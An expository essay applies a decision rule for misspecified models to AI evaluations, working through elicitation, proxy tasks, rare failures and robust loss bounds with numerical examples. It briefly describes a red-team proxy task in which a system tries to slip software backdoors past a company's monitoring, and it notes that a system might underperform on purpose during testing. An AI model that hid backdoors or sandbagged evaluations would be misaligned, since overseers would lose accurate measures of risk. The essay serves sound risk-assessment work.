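# Setting conservative bounds on AI deployment risk from evaluation results with a decision rule for misspecified models

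## What an evaluation shows about a deployed AI system

An AI evaluation tests an AI system under set conditions to learn what it can do or how it tends to behave. Developers evaluate their most advanced systems before release, and outside groups, including government institutes, run their own tests. People want to know how much harm could follow once the system is in wide use, when users will try things the testers never did, but no test measures this directly. Inferring it from test results requires statistical models, which their builders know simplify the real world.

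*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for making decisions with models that the decision-maker takes seriously but believes to be wrong. Its examples are a climate policy and an investment. The paper does not apply the rule to AI evaluations, so any calculation that does so is only an illustration.

### From a test to an estimate of risk

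A capability is a skill rather than a tendency. For example, a system may be able to write a convincing scam letter but hardly ever do so. The distinction is hard to draw exactly, so *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, uses a practical definition in which a capability evaluation produces an upper bound on the score that particular models will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment.

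Estimating a deployed AI system's risk from an evaluation takes four steps. Suppose a company lets an AI system write part of its software and worries that the system could plant backdoors, which are hidden flaws that let an intruder in later. The company first chooses a risk measure, here the number of backdoors that end up in its code each month. It cannot wait and count them, so it builds a proxy task, a set of programming problems on which the system tries to slip a backdoor past the company's monitoring. The third step is elicitation, the effort to get the system's best performance in the test. A red team (people who play the attacker) revises prompts until the attacks are as good as the team can make them. The last step is extrapolation, in which analysts use the test results to make a cautious estimate of how many backdoors might end up in the company's code during the real deployment.

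Elicitation can involve rewording the instructions, giving the system tools, having several copies criticise each other's answers, or fine-tuning the system, which means training it further on the task. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that without such work testers may significantly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could get out of a system. All of this work relies on stand-ins, as Redwood Research points out. Testers cannot recruit the real attackers, so they use people who are at least as dangerous. A red team of a hundred full-time contractors may well be a fair stand-in for the world's lone terrorists, since it has more people and probably more skill.

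### Lower bounds and upper bounds

An AI system that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can break into that network. A failure is weaker evidence, because the system may lack the skill, or the testers may have phrased the request badly or stopped after too few attempts. A raw result is therefore a lower bound on ability, meaning that the system can do at least this much. A decision about safety needs an upper bound, a level that the system's ability, or the harm from it, will not exceed.

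Developers' safety plans tend not to address this difference. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which developers list the ways the system could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, try to get the system to do the tasks, and hold back release or further training if it succeeds. A company that releases a system on the basis of these tests relies on the unstated assumption that if testers could not get the system to perform well, it is probably safe to deploy.

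In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the best a system can do. This only partly conflicts with Redwood Research's definition, in which the purpose of the evaluation is to establish an upper bound. First, Barnett and Thiergart make an exception, in principle, for misuse by people, where testers only have to do better than the attackers at elicitation, which is easier than finding the system's true limit. Testers may manage this if they can fine-tune the system and the attackers cannot, though Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this standard. Second, the upper bound in Redwood Research's definition depends on both the test result and an argument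 that the stand-in was at least as dangerous as the real thing, and without that argument the result gives only a lower bound.

### Four gaps between the test and the world

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict what happens in the real world. Splitting this problem into four parts makes it easier to extrapolate from test results.

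Success at a proxy task does not show that a system can cause the real harm. A system that can find flaws in a small practice program may still be unable to shut down a hospital, whose network has defenders and backups. A proxy task can also understate the danger, which is the worse error. Failure at the task is reassuring only if the harm requires success at it, as Barnett and Thiergart note in *Declare and Justify*, and an attacker who uses the system to talk a hospital clerk out of a password does not need to find flaws in any program. Even a well-chosen proxy measures only what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) therefore urges caution about using evaluation results in risk management, since they cannot express risk on their own. Someone still has to supply the likelihood and severity of the harm.

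An evaluation can also miss rare failures because it includes far fewer trials than the deployed system will have uses. Suppose that a customer-service system gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 conversations, and that its developer tests it on 1,000. The chance that the developer sees no dangerous answers is about 99%. Over ten million conversations with real customers, the same system will give around a hundred. This problem would remain even if the test were a perfect proxy, with its conversations drawn at random from the real ones.

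Systems also change after they are tested. A developer might test a model in March, then train it further and connect it to customers' email accounts by June. The March result applies to a weaker system without email access. Redwood Research proposes treating the deployment as fixed for an interval and testing again as conditions change. That can work while the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Once anyone can download the model, the red team would have to match whatever the whole machine-learning research community could do with it, including with techniques it may yet invent, and probably no developer can assemble such a team. Evaluating a model that nobody has trained yet is harder still, because there is nothing to test.

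The remaining gap is between the ability a test elicits and the system's full ability. A system might fail a hard chemistry problem when a tester asks it once in plain words, but solve it when a user gives it a calculator and twenty tries. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, warns in its guidelines that even when outsiders cannot fine-tune a model, it is hard to put a ceiling on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve, and a widely deployed model will have many users trying many approaches. A system might also underperform on purpose. For such reasons, *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls a claim about a model's capabilities "really just a claim about a testing configuration" when it is made without describing how they were elicited.

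### The decision to deploy

After testing an AI system, its developer must decide whether to deploy it or hold it back. Decision theorists describe such a choice in terms of states, acts, consequences and utilities, a framework that *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) traces to Leonard Savage's work of 1954. A state is one way the world might be, in every respect that affects the result and that the decision-maker does not control. This example has two states, one in which the system, if released, would enable a serious incident within a year and one in which it would not. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state, and the developer's two acts are deploying the system and holding it back. Utility is a number for how good a consequence is. Suppose deploying has a utility of 1 if the year brings ordinary benefit without an incident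 and −99 if there is an incident, while holding back has a utility of 0 in either state.

| Act | The system would enable an incident | It would not |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | −99 | 1 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

A probability model assigns a probability to each state. If a model gives the incident probability *p*, the expected utility of deploying is

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−99) = 1 − 100*p*,

so deploying beats holding back when *p* is below 1%. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among acts obey certain axioms chooses as if they had one utility function and one probability model, and maximised expected utility. That is a strong result, but it gives the developer no help in finding *p*.

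### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Formenti divides uncertainty into three kinds, following a 2016 proposal by the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci. Risk is the uncertainty that remains when the chooser has a single, fully specified model and trusts it. If the developer knows that *p* is 0.5%, an incident may still happen, but the value of deploying is known to be 0.5, so the developer deploys.

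Ambiguity means not knowing which of several models is correct, while being sure that one of them is. The developer's analysts might have a set *Q* of three models that make different assumptions about how often people attempt an attack. The models put *p* at 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.8%, so the expected utility of deploying is 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, respectively. They are structured models, meaning that each has a stated scientific or practical rationale. A developer who follows the max-min rule scores each act by its worst expected utility over the models in *Q* and takes the act with the highest score. Deploying scores 0.2 and holding back scores 0, so this developer deploys too.

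The classic reason not to average the three models into a single risk figure comes from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the reverse. Ellsberg still thought the pair of choices reasonable, since each time the bettor takes the bet whose odds are known.

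Everyone knows that the urn holds between 0 and 60 black balls, so the true number is certainly on the list of possibilities. Under misspecification, the truth is not on the list, because no model in *Q* is correct. For example, the developer's three models may all assume that attackers will be no better at prompting than the red team was. If that is false, *p* could be 3%, and deploying would be worth −2. The max-min rule does not account for this possibility, since 3% is not in *Q*. It only guards against uncertainty about which model in *Q* is correct.

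A "correct" probability for a single release can sound odd, but Formenti offers a way to read it. Under ambiguity, decision makers accept that with enough further evidence their beliefs would settle on some member of *Q*, whereas under misspecification they will not commit to that. Asking whether more evidence would help also sorts the four gaps fairly well. Ten times as many trials would greatly narrow the gap between few trials and many uses, but if a proxy task has little to do with the harm, they would only bring the estimate closer to the wrong number.

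*Distributionally robust portfolio maximisation and marginal utility pricing* (2021) notes that the distinction between ambiguity and misspecification "may appear artificial". But if the developer removed the distinction by putting every conceivable distribution into *Q*, then *Q* would contain the distribution on which an incident is certain. The worst expected utility of deploying would be −99, and the developer would hold back every system whatever the tests had found. For test results to affect the decision, *Q* has to stay small, and the possibility that all of *Q* is wrong has to be handled separately. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues do this by also considering the unstructured models, which are all the other probability distributions, with a penalty that rises with their distance from *Q*.

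Other people also have to live with the developer's decision. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, requires developers who sign up to add a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for under-elicitation and for capability gains after the assessment. The code gives no formula for it, and a developer's private sense of caution is not an adequate substitute. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a ranking of acts objectively rational when the chooser can convince others that it is reasonable, for instance with arguments from scientific theory. A safety margin should meet roughly that standard. Can a worst-case rule based on admittedly simplified models turn test results into a bound on harm that people outside the company should accept?

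## The robust criterion and the bound it gives

The rule that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose adds one term to the max-min rule, which itself extends expected utility. A developer who trusts a single model *q* scores an act *f* by its expected utility under that model,

*V*(*f*) = E_q[*u*(*f*)],

where *u*(*f*) is the utility of the act's consequence and E_q is the average under the probabilities in *q*.

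The max-min rule takes the lowest such score over the models in *Q*:

*V*(*f*) = min over *q* in *Q* of E_q[*u*(*f*)].

The statistician Abraham Wald built a theory of decisions on this idea in 1950, with *Q* as a list of rival hypotheses about how the data arise. In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for the rule, but their set of probabilities is subjective. It is whatever set fits a person's choices, and it has no formal connection to outside information about the probabilities. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues follow Wald and take *Q* as given, which suits a developer whose analysts write down their models before anyone makes a decision. Unlike Wald, they do not assume that *Q* contains the correct model.

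### A price for leaving the set

Without that assumption, the rule becomes

*V*(*f*) = min over all *p* of { E_p[*u*(*f*)] + min over *q* in *Q* of *c*(*p*, *q*) }.

Here *p* can be any probability distribution over the states, even one that nobody has reason to believe. The penalty *c*(*p*, *q*) grows with the distance between *p* and *q*, and is zero only if the two are identical. Minimizing over *q* selects the structured model nearest to *p*, so the penalty applied depends on how far *p* is from the set *Q* as a whole. Models in *Q* carry no penalty, so an act can never score higher than it does under the max-min rule. It scores lower if its expected utility under some distribution outside *Q* falls below the max-min value by more than the penalty.

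We can picture the criterion as a game in which an opponent sees the developer's chosen act and then picks the probabilities that make it look worst, but is penalized for moving away from the developer's models. Nobody needs to believe that the distributions the opponent picks are correct. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe the unstructured models as a "protective belt" around the structured ones, used to show how badly an act could turn out if the structured models were somewhat wrong.

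Hansen and the economist Thomas Sargent had already used the penalty with a single baseline model in *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty* (2001), borrowing from engineers who design controls for machines that their equations describe only approximately. Any rival model, however well motivated, was treated as just another distribution near the baseline. Hansen and Sargent's *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (2022) replaced the baseline with a set of structured models, and the 2025 paper supplied the axioms. The change matters if, say, one team of analysts builds a model from red-team attacks and another builds one from records of past incidents. A single baseline would require the developer to apply a penalty for using whichever model was not the baseline, whereas a set can include both models without penalizing either.

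A developer could instead add to *Q* every distribution within some fixed distance of it and keep using the max-min rule. Hansen and Sargent give a reason against this when the developer makes a series of decisions over time. Suppose the developer plans in March what to do in June for each possible test result. The plan is dynamically consistent if the developer will still want to follow it in June. Under the max-min rule, the usual way to ensure this is to enlarge the set of models until any model's prediction for one period can be combined with any other model's prediction for the next. If relative entropy defines the original set, the enlargement adds so many models that Hansen and Sargent call the resulting decisions "implausibly cautious". They found that a penalty on distance gives consistent plans without the enlargement.

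### The version that people can compute

The most convenient penalty is *c*(*p*, *q*) = λ*R*(*p*‖*q*), where *R* is relative entropy. It is the average, under *p*, of the logarithm of how much more likely each state is under *p* than under *q*:

*R*(*p*‖*q*) = sum over states *s* of *p*(*s*) × ln[*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)].

Relative entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms (ln). If a model gives an incident a probability of 0.1%, a distribution that puts it at 1% is 0.014 nats away, one that puts it at 50% is 2.76 nats away, and one that makes it certain is 6.91 nats away (ln 1,000). Relative entropy depends on which distribution is the starting point, unlike an ordinary distance. If the model instead puts the incident at 50%, a distribution that puts it at 0.1% is 0.69 nats away.

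The penalty weight λ is the utility penalty the opponent incurs for each nat of divergence from *Q*, so a high λ keeps the opponent close to *Q*. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved in a 2021 draft that the score of every act approaches its max-min score as λ grows without limit. They therefore read the max-min rule as the attitude of someone who may well know that all the models are wrong but does not worry about it. A low λ expresses more worry about misspecification.

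Searching through all possible distributions for the worst one sounds impractical. Fortunately, the two minimisations can change places, so an analyst can take one structured model at a time, find the worst distribution around it, and then keep the lowest of the results. For a single model, the worst distribution has an exact formula. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, derive it with calculus for the case where the doubt is about the weights on different models, and the same algebra works when the doubt is about the probabilities of states. They minimise expected utility plus the penalty, subject to the condition that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative to zero for each state gives

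*p*(*s*) proportional to *q*(*s*) × exp(−*u*(*s*)/λ),

so each state's probability grows or shrinks according to how bad the state is. This is exponential tilting. Putting the tilted distribution back into the criterion leaves

*V*(*f*) = min over *q* in *Q* of −λ ln E_q[exp(−*u*(*f*)/λ)].

The unstructured models no longer appear in the criterion, so analysts only have to average exp(−*u*/λ) under each structured model. They can do this by hand for a small problem and by simulation for a large one. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that a family of penalties, including relative entropy, requires only averages under the structured models.

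### One rare incident

Suppose a deployed AI system could cause one kind of incident, which would cost *L* = 100, and the developer's only structured model gives it a probability of ε = 0.001. These numbers are invented. Utility is −100 if the incident happens and 0 otherwise. It is easier to work with the robust loss, which is the negative of *V*:

robust loss = λ ln(1 + ε(e^(*L*/λ) − 1)).

| Penalty weight λ | Probability of the incident after tilting | Robust loss |
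|---|---|---|
| No limit (full trust) | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.27% | 0.17 |
| 20 | 12.9% | 2.75 |
| 10 | 95.7% | 31.4 |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 65.5 |

The row for λ = 20 illustrates the calculation. Tilting multiplies the odds of the incident by e^(*L*/λ), which is e^5, or about 148. The model's odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 6.7, a probability of 12.9%, so the expected loss is 12.9. The tilted distribution is 0.51 nats from the model, and the opponent's penalty is λ times that distance, or 10.2. Subtracting the penalty from the expected loss leaves about 2.75.

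Hansen and Sargent quote the statistician Irving Good, who wrote in 1952 that a worst-case solution is reasonable only if the distribution behind it is reasonable. Good meant the weights a person puts on hypotheses before seeing data, but the middle column of the table allows a similar check. A developer who uses λ = 20 should be able to say why a 12.9% chance is worth guarding against when the model's estimate is 0.1%. At λ = 10 the developer would be acting almost as if the incident were certain, and only the penalty would soften the effect.

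Between those two rows the robust loss rises more than tenfold. The change comes around λ = *L*/ln(1/ε), which is 14.5 here. Well below that value, the tilted distribution makes the incident nearly certain and the formula reduces to

robust loss ≈ *L* − λ ln(1/ε).

For λ = 10 this gives 30.9, a little under the exact figure, and for λ = 5 it matches to one decimal place.

The same approximation holds when λ stays fixed and the harm *L* grows. At λ = 20, the robust loss is 2.75 for an incident with *L* = 100, 62.7 for *L* = 200 and 161.8 for *L* = 300, while the ordinary expected losses are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Once *L* is well past λ ln(1/ε), which is 138 here, each further unit of harm adds nearly a full unit to the robust loss, even though the incident's probability under the model is still only one in a thousand.

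Better evidence about the probability lowers the robust loss much less. If further testing justified a model with ε = 0.0001, the expected loss of the incident that costs 300 would fall by 90%, but its robust loss would fall only from 162 to 116. Every further tenfold cut in ε would lower the robust loss by at most another 46. This follows from the premise, although some people will find it far too cautious. A developer who doubts the model has to doubt its very small probabilities too, and only those probabilities kept the expected loss of a severe harm low.

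### When there are several models

With more than one model in *Q*, the developer computes the robust loss under each and keeps the highest. In the earlier example with three models, the max-min rule favoured deploying, by 0.2 to 0. With λ = 100, deploying scores 0.66, 0.14 and −0.37 under the three models. Holding back still scores 0 because its utility is the same in both states, whatever their probabilities. Deploying is judged by its worst score, −0.37, so even this mild distrust reverses the decision.

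Distrust of the models can also change which one determines the result. Suppose one model predicts a 10% chance of a nuisance with a loss of 10, and another predicts a 0.5% chance of a serious incident with a loss of 100. Their expected losses are 1 and 0.5, so the first model determines the max-min result. At λ = 20 the robust losses are 1.26 and 11.0, so the second model determines the robust result. The order reverses because an error of a given size in the probabilities can add more to the expected loss when the worst outcome is worse. Analysts who keep only the model with the highest expected loss, assuming it is the most cautious, could therefore discard the model that determines the robust result.

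### What the robust loss guarantees

The criterion takes a minimum over all distributions, and the true distribution is one of them, whatever it is. Call it *p**, and write *D*(*p**, *Q*) for its relative entropy from the nearest model in *Q*. Since a minimum cannot exceed any of the values it runs over,

*V*(*f*) ≤ E_p*[*u*(*f*)] + λ*D*(*p**, *Q*).

Changing signs turns utilities into losses:

true expected loss ≤ robust loss + λ × *D*(*p**, *Q*).

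The one-line proof does not assume that any structured model is correct. In the example with one rare incident and λ = 20, the robust loss is 2.75, and the guarantee for different true probabilities is as follows.

| True probability | True expected loss | Distance from the model (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0 | 2.75 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.014 | 3.03 |
| 12.9% | 12.9 | 0.51 | 12.9 |
| 50% | 50 | 2.76 | 58.0 |

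The bound is tight at 12.9%, because that is the distribution the tilting produced, and has some slack on either side. Above about 78% the bound exceeds 100, so it is useless, because the developer already knew the loss could not be more than 100.

Reporting the robust loss by itself as the bound would be a mistake. A robust loss of 2.75 covers true incident probabilities up to 2.75%, but if the true probability is 12.9%, the expected loss is nearly five times that figure. The max-min rule has a worse version of this problem because it doesn't indicate how far off its result might be when the truth lies outside *Q*. The robust criterion gives the rate at which the bound weakens, which is 20 units of loss per nat in this example.

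Nobody can observe the distance *D*(*p**, *Q*), because nobody knows *p**. But a developer can publish the statement that if the true distribution is within half a nat of the structured models, the expected loss is at most 2.75 + 20 × 0.5 = 12.75. People outside the company can then ask why half a nat is enough, or point to a difference between the tests and real use that would put the true distribution further away. The inequality holds for every λ, but a lower λ gives a bound that starts higher and weakens more slowly as the distance grows, so λ has to be chosen separately.

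Adding models to *Q* has two opposite effects on the bound. With λ fixed, a larger set can only raise the robust loss, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show in their draft, and can only reduce the distance between *Q* and the truth. Suppose an analyst makes a good case for adding a second model, under which the incident has a probability of 1%. The robust loss at λ = 20 rises from 2.75 to 18.1. If the true probability is 1%, the bound rises from 3.03 to 18.1, and the extra caution is unnecessary. If the true probability is 50%, the bound falls from 58.0 to 50.4. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also warn against treating λ as fixed in such comparisons, since a developer with a richer set of models may have less reason to fear that all of them are wrong. Raising λ for that reason could cancel the increase in robust loss.

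The inequality bounds the expected loss from deploying an AI system under particular conditions, not the system's capability. In this example, where the loss is either 0 or 100, an expected loss of at most 12.75 means that the probability of an incident is at most 12.75%, so an incident is still possible. If the company offers the same system to ten vetted customers instead of the public, the probability of an incident and the resulting loss may both fall, which would lower the bound even though the system's capability is unchanged. Barnett and Thiergart's objection, that testers have no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached a system's limit, therefore still stands. The criterion treats the objection as a reason to think that *D*(*p**, *Q*) might be large.

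### Events that every model leaves out

Relative entropy contains the ratio *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*). If a structured model *q* gives a state zero probability and *p* does not, the ratio is infinite and so is the penalty. As a result, if every structured model gives an event zero probability, so does every distribution that can affect the criterion, however low λ is. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call penalties that become infinite in this way "divergences".

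In the formula for the single incident, the robust loss is 0 at every λ when ε = 0. If the model instead gives the incident one chance in a billion, the robust loss is 2.0 at λ = 5 and 58.6 at λ = 2. The developer can therefore lower λ to correct for a model that badly underestimates a danger, but no value of λ corrects for a set of models that all leave the danger out. In that case the guarantee is still true but uninformative, because the true distribution is infinitely far from *Q* and the bound is infinite.

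Analysts can easily put zeros into their models accidentally. Suppose testers ask an AI system 50 times to carry out an attack and it fails every time. An analyst who estimates the success rate as successes divided by attempts will enter 0/50, and the robust loss from such attacks will be zero at any level of distrust. Zeros can also come from leaving states out of the models. If each of the developer's models assumes that an incident affects a single customer and costs at most 100, the robust loss cannot exceed 100, even as λ approaches zero. A flaw that reached every customer at once and cost 10,000 would not enter the calculation.

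If even one structured model gives the flaw that reaches every customer a small positive probability, the criterion can take the flaw into account by raising that probability. So it may be worth including a model that most of the analysts consider unlikely, provided somebody can give a rationale for it. The alternative is to change the penalty. The infinite penalty follows from one of the axioms, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that without that axiom the penalty need not be a divergence, so other measures of distance can be used.

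Very heavy tails cause the opposite problem. The closed form requires the average of exp(loss/λ) to be finite, a condition that Hansen and Sargent attach to their derivation. If losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, the robust loss is 13.9 at λ = 20 but infinite at λ = 10 or below. If they follow a power law, in which enormous losses are rare but not vanishingly so, the robust loss is infinite at every λ, and an analyst can no longer use the criterion to distinguish a careful deployment from a reckless one. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues avoid this by considering only acts with finitely many possible consequences. An analyst can also avoid it by capping the loss, but this assigns zero probability to any loss above the cap.

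## The axioms behind the criterion

The guarantee in the last section is arithmetic and holds whether or not anyone uses the robust loss to make decisions, so it does not explain why a developer should rank acts by that loss. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues justify the ranking with axioms, which are conditions on how a person ranks acts. They prove that people whose rankings meet these conditions choose as if they were using the criterion, so the case for the rule is only as strong as the axioms.

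### Two rankings of the same acts

The axioms concern two rankings. The mental ranking contains only comparisons the developer could defend to other people, so it may leave some pairs of acts unranked. The behavioural ranking describes what the developer would choose, and it must be complete because the developer has to act. In the mental ranking, one act is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high under every structured model. Each score allows for the possibility that its model is wrong.

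In the earlier release decision, deploying had a utility of 1 without an incident and −99 with one, and the chance of an incident was 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.8% under three models. Suppose the developer could also deploy with monitoring, which slightly lowers the utility without an incident, to 0.9, and roughly halves the harm from an incident, for a utility of −49. With λ = 100, the scores are as follows.

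| Act | 0.2% model | 0.5% model | 0.8% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0.66 | 0.14 | −0.37 |
| Deploy with monitoring | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Monitored deployment has the highest score under every model, so it comes first in the mental ranking. The other two acts are not ranked against each other, because deploying without monitoring scores higher than holding back under two models and lower under the third. This incomplete ranking still lets the developer discard unmonitored deployment without first deciding how cautious to be, much as statisticians discard a decision rule that always does worse than another rule. But if monitoring were unavailable, the developer would need a further principle to choose between the other two acts.

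### What the axioms require

Two axioms connect the rankings. Consistency requires the developer's choices to follow the mental ranking wherever it ranks two acts, so the developer must prefer monitored deployment to unmonitored deployment. Caution applies when one of the options is sure, meaning that its consequence is the same in every state. Unless the mental ranking puts the uncertain act at least as high as the sure one, the developer takes the sure one. Holding back is worth 0 in both states of this example, so a developer who cannot monitor holds back. (In practice, delay has uncertain costs too.)

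Objective *Q*-coherence requires the mental ranking to treat two acts as equally good if every structured model in *Q* gives probability 1 to their having the same consequence. Suppose two release plans differ only in what happens if thieves copy the AI system, and every model gives theft zero probability. The developer must then be indifferent between the plans, even if only one of them would contain the damage. The infinite penalty on events that every model leaves out comes from this axiom. It seems to be the least attractive of the axioms for safety work, and the criterion keeps its form without it.

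Under subjective *Q*-coherence, any single structured model sets a ceiling on the value of every act. If the 0.8% model were exactly right, deploying would be worth 0.2, so the axiom requires the developer to prefer any sure gain above 0.2 to deploying. Mixtures of structured models, such as the average of two of them, also set ceilings. An unstructured distribution does not do so for every act. For example, if the chance of an incident were 3%, deploying would be worth −2, but the developer need not accept a sure loss of 1 to avoid deploying. With λ = 100, deploying scores −0.37, so the developer would rather deploy than take that loss.

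Weak certainty-independence applies to diluted acts, in which a lottery gives a plan, say, a one-in-ten chance of going ahead and otherwise produces a fixed result. If the developer prefers one diluted plan to another, changing the fixed result must not reverse the preference, but changing the amount of dilution may. For example, under the 0.8% model, deploying scores −0.37 and loses to holding back, but a one-in-ten chance of deploying, with holding back otherwise, scores about +0.02 and wins. The stakes are a tenth as large, so an error in the model can do less damage. A companion axiom, convexity, covers hedging. If two acts are each at least as good as a third in the mental ranking, so is any mixture of the two.

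The last three axioms relate the rankings across different sets of models. Monotonicity means that removing models cannot undo a mental ranking, so monitored deployment still beats unmonitored deployment if analysts discard the 0.5% model. Separability means that if monitored deployment wins under each of the three models alone, it also wins when the developer considers all three. Lower semicontinuity rules out certain jumps in the rankings as the models change gradually. If holding back is at least as good as deploying under models that put the probability of the incident at 0.61%, 0.601%, 0.6001% and so on, it must also be at least as good under a model that puts it at exactly 0.6%.

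### The representation theorem

Theorem 1 of the paper states that the two rankings satisfy these axioms, along with some routine conditions such as transitivity, if and only if there are a utility function *u* and a penalty *c* that produce both rankings for every set *Q*. In the mental ranking, *f* is at least as good as *g* when

min over *p* of { E_p[*u*(*f*)] + *c*(*p*, *q*) } ≥ min over *p* of { E_p[*u*(*g*)] + *c*(*p*, *q*) } for every *q* in *Q*.

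The behavioural ranking orders acts by the robust criterion from the last section, with the same *u* and *c*.

The utility function is unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit, and once those are chosen, the penalty is also unique. The axioms contribute to the formula roughly as follows.

| Axiom | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Weak certainty-independence and convexity | Each model's score is a worst case of expected utility plus a penalty |
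| Subjective *Q*-coherence | The penalty is zero at a structured model and positive elsewhere |
| Objective *Q*-coherence | The penalty is infinite for events the model rules out |
| Monotonicity and separability | The mental ranking requires agreement across all of *Q* |
| Lower semicontinuity | Some model in *Q* attains the lowest score |
| Consistency | Choices depend on the models' scores |
| Caution | The lowest of those scores decides |

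Relative entropy does not appear in the table because these axioms leave the form of the penalty open. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) adapts the same framework to statistical estimation and shows how further axioms select particular penalties. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the relative entropy version separately, from a longer list of axioms on the behavioural ranking alone.

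The choice of penalty can greatly affect the robust loss. If the Gini index replaces relative entropy, an act's score is its expected utility minus the variance of its utility divided by 2λ, as long as the utilities do not vary too widely. In the earlier example of one incident with a loss of 100 and a probability of 0.1%, the robust loss at λ = 20 is 2.75 with relative entropy and 0.35 with the Gini index. The two penalties nearly coincide for small departures from the model, but the Gini penalty rises much faster when a distribution makes a rare event many times more likely. A developer can satisfy all the axioms in the table with either penalty.

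### Neutrality towards misspecification

The axioms also show that a developer who uses the simpler max-min rule gives up any allowance for model error. Full independence, the condition behind ordinary expected utility, requires that mixing two acts with any third act in the same proportion never changes their ranking. Proposition 3 shows that if the mental ranking satisfies full independence, each model's score is its plain expected utility and the developer's choices follow the max-min rule over *Q*.

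Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 axioms use certainty-independence, which is weaker than full independence but stronger than the weak version. It requires only that the ranking of an act and a sure result stay the same when both are mixed with another sure result, in any proportion. This still rules out the reversal described above, in which the developer rejected a deployment but accepted a one-in-ten chance of it. Proposition 4 shows that certainty-independence again leads to max-min over *Q*, because every distribution outside *Q* and its mixtures then has an infinite penalty.

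Theorem 2 derives the same rule from the developer's choices. A developer is neutral towards misspecification if they choose one act over another whenever its expected utility is at least as high under every model in *Q*. Within this framework, the neutral developers are exactly those who use max-min. In the release example, a neutral developer must deploy, since deploying has a positive expected utility under all three models. A developer with λ = 100 and no monitoring holds back only because all three models might be wrong.

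A company that runs several risk models and acts on the most pessimistic one has guarded against ambiguity but not against misspecification. This is easy to miss because the result is usually called a worst case. Outsiders also cannot infer from the company's choices why it ignores misspecification. It might have good reason to think that one of its models is correct, or it might know that they are all wrong and not care.

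The conclusion applies to a worst case over the structured models alone. Andrews and colleagues also allow a max-min rule over a wider set that includes unstructured distributions near the model, and this rule offers some protection against misspecification. Their framework permits it because, unlike subjective *Q*-coherence, the framework does not require a positive penalty everywhere outside the model. A developer who prefers the wider set must still defend its boundary, because the rule fully counts distributions just inside it and ignores those just outside.

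A developer who distrusts the models still takes them into account. If every structured model makes event *A* at least as likely as event *B*, a developer offered the same prize on either will be willing to bet on *A*. This follows from Proposition 5 for a family of penalties that includes relative entropy.

### Caution as a choice

Consistency is hard to dispute, since anyone who violates it acts against comparisons they could defend. Caution is more contentious. The best argument for it is probably about the burden of proof. If releasing is worse than holding back under one defensible model, the people exposed to the risk can point to that model, and the developer has no argument that should persuade them to disregard it.

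But caution means that a single model in *Q* can be enough to rule out a deployment, however little support that model has. It also prevents the developer from deeply distrusting each model while taking a moderate view of which model to rely on, because Proposition 2 shows that, under the full set of axioms, being more averse to misspecification is the same as being more averse to uncertainty in general.

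Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore work out what happens without caution. In Proposition 7, the mental ranking keeps its form, and choices depend on a combined score that never falls when every model's score rises. The combined score could be the minimum or an average. The scores for unmonitored deployment were 0.66, 0.14 and −0.37, which average about 0.14, so a developer who uses the average deploys, despite distrusting each model exactly as much as the developer who uses the minimum and holds back.

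Between these lies a smooth Bayesian version. The developer gives each model *q* a weight μ(*q*), called a prior, and combines the robust scores *V_q*(*f*) as

*V*(*f*) = −ξ ln [ sum over *q* in *Q* of μ(*q*) × exp(−*V_q*(*f*)/ξ) ].

The parameter ξ measures trust in the weights, just as λ measures trust in the models. With equal weights and λ = 100, the results for unmonitored deployment are as follows.

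| ξ | Combined score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (weights fully trusted) | 0.15 | Deploy |
| 1 | 0.06 | Deploy |
| 0.5 | −0.02 | Hold back |
| 0.1 | −0.26 | Hold back |
| Approaching 0 | −0.37 | Hold back |

The top and bottom rows illustrate Proposition 8. As ξ grows without limit, the rule becomes a weighted average of the robust scores. As ξ approaches zero, it becomes the robust criterion, provided every model has positive weight. If both ξ and λ grow without limit, the rule becomes ordinary Bayesian expected utility, which is 0.5 here.

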